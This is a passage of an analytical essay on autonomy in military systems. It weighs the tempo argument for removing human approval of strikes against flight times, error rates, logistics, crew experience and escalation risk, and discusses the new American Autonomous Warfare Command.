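DefenseScoop doesn't identify who authorised the two shots. It calls the aircraft "autonomous-capable", while *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) covered the November test under the tag "semiautonomous". Both labels could be right, since an aircraft may fly itself and still need an order to fire.

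In an Australian test in December 2025, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile while flying with a piloted fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft. The three aircraft shared targeting data and the MQ-28 moved itself into position, but it fired only after people aboard the E-7A authorised the shot. This was a single shot in a planned test, with no risk of mistaking the target for an airliner, so it doesn't show how long people would keep that decision against a determined enemy.

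The American programme could extend the machine's work from flying to choosing targets without building a new aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reported that the Air Force had bought the mission software under separate contracts from the airframes, so a software update could make the change. If autonomy is a property of machines alone, that update would be the main concern. But a fleet of 500 aircraft with too few people to direct them might put much the same pressure on human control earlier, while the software still had a place for a human decision.

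### Ships without crews

Uncrewed ships are a useful comparison because they are slow. At 20 knots, a ship travels about 200 metres in the 20 seconds a person takes to approve a target, and needs more than ten days to cross 5,000 nautical miles. Saving a few seconds of steering is therefore not a reason to remove the crew.

Navies also want to remove crews for reasons other than speed. DARPA's Defiant, a 180-foot vessel christened in August 2025, has no bunks, galley or toilets because its designers assumed from the start that nobody would live on it. That made it smaller and cheaper. Its purpose was to show that a ship could stay at sea for long periods without anyone aboard to repair it.

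Earlier test ships had crews on board part of the time. In 2021 one of them, the Nomad, sailed about 4,400 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98% of the way under automatic control. People took over for the Panama Canal. That September another, the Ranger, launched a large missile from a container on its deck. The Navy wanted such ships to carry extra missiles for the fleet, with people elsewhere deciding when to fire them. In 2025 it replaced separate plans for large and medium uncrewed ships with a single family of simpler craft that carry weapons or sensors in containers.

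The 98% figure covers only autonomy in navigation, not in the use of force. A vessel can also have no crew and very little autonomy of either kind. Ukraine, for example, has sunk several Russian warships with naval drones that pilots ashore steered by satellite link.

### Where the rest of the time goes

The 100-second cycle leaves out the time a weapon takes to reach its target. If a drone has to fly for ten minutes, the whole attack with the faster machines takes 628 seconds when a person approves it and 608 when no one does, so removing the approval shortens the attack by about 3%. Making the computers a hundred times faster hardly changes that percentage.

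The duel also ends differently. The force without an approval step launches after 8 seconds and the other after 28, and both drones are in the air long before the first one arrives, so each side may well hit the other. The 20-second lead was decisive when every attack landed instantly, but here it matters very little unless the target can move out of the way in that time.

A long flight also allows a person to review the target after launch. If the operator can call the drone back, someone can spend far longer than 20 seconds examining the target during the ten-minute flight, without adding any delay. This requires a working link to the drone, so it is more practical in some wars than in others.

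A large number of attacks also doesn't necessarily require fast approval. On a half-hour mission, 20 uncrewed aircraft with two missiles each could make at most 40 attacks, and one person who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 13 minutes to review them all. As with Maven's targets, adding reviewers raises the number an army can check in an hour, though it can't shorten the wait for any single decision. More staff could often solve the same problem as Husain and Allen's "infinite" supply of decisions.

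Human review also has value, which the model doesn't include. Suppose 5% of the targets that software proposes are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. With approval, the force makes about 130 attacks an hour, of which about 1.3 are wrong. Without it, the force makes 450, of which 22 or 23 are wrong. Removing approval multiplies the pace by about 3.5 and the mistakes by about 17, and some of those mistakes may be attacks on the force's own troops.

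Hardly any army could sustain 450 attacks an hour without running out of weapons. By press estimates, the United States used at least 100 THAAD missile interceptors, around a quarter of its stock, in the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Replacing that many takes years. Husain and Allen expect robots to simplify supply because they need only energy and ammunition. But fuel and ammunition already make up most of what a mechanised army has to move, and it would have to transport the robots too.

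Speed of thought can matter more in a headquarters. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that staffs modelled on Napoleon's are too slow, and that AI can cut decisions from days to minutes. Most of that saving comes from preparing the decision faster. If the whole process takes five minutes and the commander's part takes 20 seconds, leaving the commander out would save less than 7% of the time.

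Johnson (2022), a critic of the whole approach, argues that AI can't reliably make command judgements that depend on understanding an enemy's intentions. AI systems have since become much better at planning and analysis, so "can't" is too strong for much staff work. Johnson's narrower point still has some force, because completing the decision loop quickly doesn't help a side that has misunderstood what it observed, and a faster machine will act on the misunderstanding sooner.

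Despite these replies, the tempo argument still applies to a fairly small set of cases in which weapons arrive within seconds, nobody can recall them, and the side that fires first survives. Close air defence is one such case, and attacks on computer networks, where no physical weapon has to travel, may be another. These cases are a poor guide to whether a ship on a ten-day voyage needs to be automated.

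### What the new American command is for

On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning that it can do some of the buying and training normally done by the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

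Vincent (2026) obtained that team's instructions of 30 November and reported them in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Because such a command needs legislation, the Pentagon also intends to consult Congress on the necessary powers by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The command's mission has official approval, but the command doesn't exist yet.

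That mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt, with engineers and businesses working closely with troops. An earlier memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, gives a similar reason, which is that America's adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year and the United States has been slow to field its own. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

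These officials worry mostly about the months that design and production take, not the 20 seconds that human approval takes. Official statements are imperfect evidence of motives, and a Pentagon that wanted to remove people from decisions to fire might prefer to talk about cost. But the cost argument is old. In Senate testimony, Scharre (2015) described how rising prices had for decades reduced the number of ships and aircraft the United States could afford, while precise missiles made each of them easier to lose. Cheap uncrewed platforms address both problems regardless of how quickly decisions to fire are made.

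Armies with too few people have another reason to automate. Ukraine, which is short of infantry, uses ground robots to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and neither job requires machine-speed reactions. Jamming also gives designers a reason to let drones finish an attack alone, even when the drone is slow and its pilot has plenty of time.

The tempo problem could still return if an army used many more drones, even if the drones were no faster. If it bought a hundred times as many without recruiting more operators, each operator would have a hundredth of the time for each drone, and approval could become the slowest step.

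### Smaller crews and new work

Taking people off a platform doesn't always reduce the number of people it needs. Between 2003 and 2012 the US Navy cut the crews of many ships under a policy called optimal manning. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the saving in pay came with higher maintenance costs and growing repair backlogs. With fewer sailors to clean, paint and fix things at sea, the work was left for shipyards. Longer deployments also wore ships out in those years, so the smaller crews weren't the only cause.

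The designers of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship went further, relying on automation to run a ship of about 3,000 tonnes with a core crew of only 40. When the first of these ships, the Freedom, went to Singapore in 2013 with ten extra sailors, auditors found that the crew still slept only about six hours a day, against the Navy's standard of eight. Contractors ashore did much of the upkeep. The Navy later raised the core crew to 50.

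These were crewed ships. A vessel with nobody aboard avoids the problem of tired sailors, but it still needs people to load it, repair it in port, monitor it remotely and go out to it when something breaks. Experience with the Predator drone had already shown how large that support crew can be. The Autonomous Warfare Command is likely to need one too, since Project Agincourt's first tasks include directing the services on career fields for robotics.

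Lindsay (2023) argues that automated decisions work best where an organisation has already created order through standard procedures and clean data, so an armed force that adopts AI will tend to build more administration around it. Lindsay warns that the resulting complexity may become unmanageable. In that case, the human part of the system would grow and become harder to see. Someone who corrects a database of ship movements may affect more attacks than an officer who approves one, though captains and investigators would not normally consider that person part of the weapon.

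### Escalation

If tempo pushes people out of some decisions, a small clash might grow into a war before anyone could stop it. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that many governments fear this, and that critics regard the American requirement for senior approval of autonomous weapons as a temporary safeguard that the speed of war could eliminate.

In 2020 researchers at the RAND Corporation, led by Yuna Huh Wong, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China and their neighbours all had widespread autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers also concluded that machines might miss signals people would understand, such as a deliberate pause, and that crewed forces might deter better because a government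 that puts its own people at risk looks more serious.

The game revealed one way for things to go wrong, but a single game can't show how likely that is. The researchers had to decide what the imaginary machines would do, and things might not have gone wrong if they had made the machines more cautious.

A real example comes from the stock market, where on 6 May 2010 the main American share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators traced the crash to an investor's program that was selling futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a rate based on trading volume regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, 27,000 of them in 14 seconds. This increased the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. Then the exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and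 prices began to recover.

The crash is strong evidence that programs can each follow their instructions and together produce an outcome none of their owners wanted. Those who warn of a "flash war" rely on this, which seems fair. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Missiles take minutes to arrive and soon run out, so people have more time than the traders had. On the other hand, the exchange could halt all traders at once, and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, whereas two hostile navies have no equivalent body to halt them and nobody can undo a missile strike.

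Commanders could adapt the five-second pause. A network might stop automatically after a set number of attacks, or whenever its own losses rose suddenly, until a person restarted it. A force that paused when its opponent did not would be at a disadvantage for those seconds, as was the force that kept human approval in the duel. The pause would be easier to accept outside the few situations in which seconds decide who survives.

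Removing people from platforms can also make a crisis less dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, explaining that they might have killed 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in wargames also retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. They were more willing to send the drone in the first place, so there may be more incidents, each less serious. In these cases people still decided how to respond. If an uncrewed aircraft's software returned fire by itself, the extra incidents would still occur, but without a person able to hold back that response.

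### If the human share keeps shrinking

The share of time a person takes up is a poor measure of how much they contribute. In the worked example, human approval rose from 20% of the cycle to 71% while the person did the same thing throughout. Removing the approval step would then cut that share from 71% to zero.

On the joint view, autonomy depends on how much a person directs a given task over a given period. If machines take over approval, the system becomes more autonomous at selecting and engaging targets during an attack. Over the whole mission it may be no more autonomous than before, because people still choose the area, the kinds of target and the time to stop. Both can be true of the same aircraft at once, so the joint view can still describe a system whose human share is shrinking. If that share falls to nothing for a particular task, then on both the joint view and the machine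 view, the machine does that task alone.

The two views differ more about the years before that happens. Someone who holds the machine view would call the aircraft autonomous as soon as its software could select and attack targets unaided, even if its pilots approved every shot for another decade. This gives a useful early warning if competition leads people to stop approving attacks, because the aircraft will be able to attack unaided before people routinely let it. But the label would stay the same afterwards, no matter which tasks the pilots stopped doing.

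The joint view can describe that decline, and Bode's spectrum from human to machine agency was meant for such changes. The view's weakness is that a gradual decline has no obvious point at which to object. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that on-the-loop supervision collapses in realistic conditions, partly because decision time shrinks. If so, a government that waits for the human share to reach zero will act too late. It would do better to set a minimum human share beforehand, such as by requiring a minimum number of seconds per target or limiting the number of weapons per operator.

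Part of the decision may also move up to software that directs many platforms at once. CSIS proposes to count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. Under that proposal, drones that can't choose targets individually could still be part of an autonomous weapon. The proposal would not cover software that waits for a person's approval, even if a commander cut the time for approval from 20 seconds to two. That cut would shorten the whole cycle from 28 seconds to 10, close to the eight seconds it would take with no approval step.
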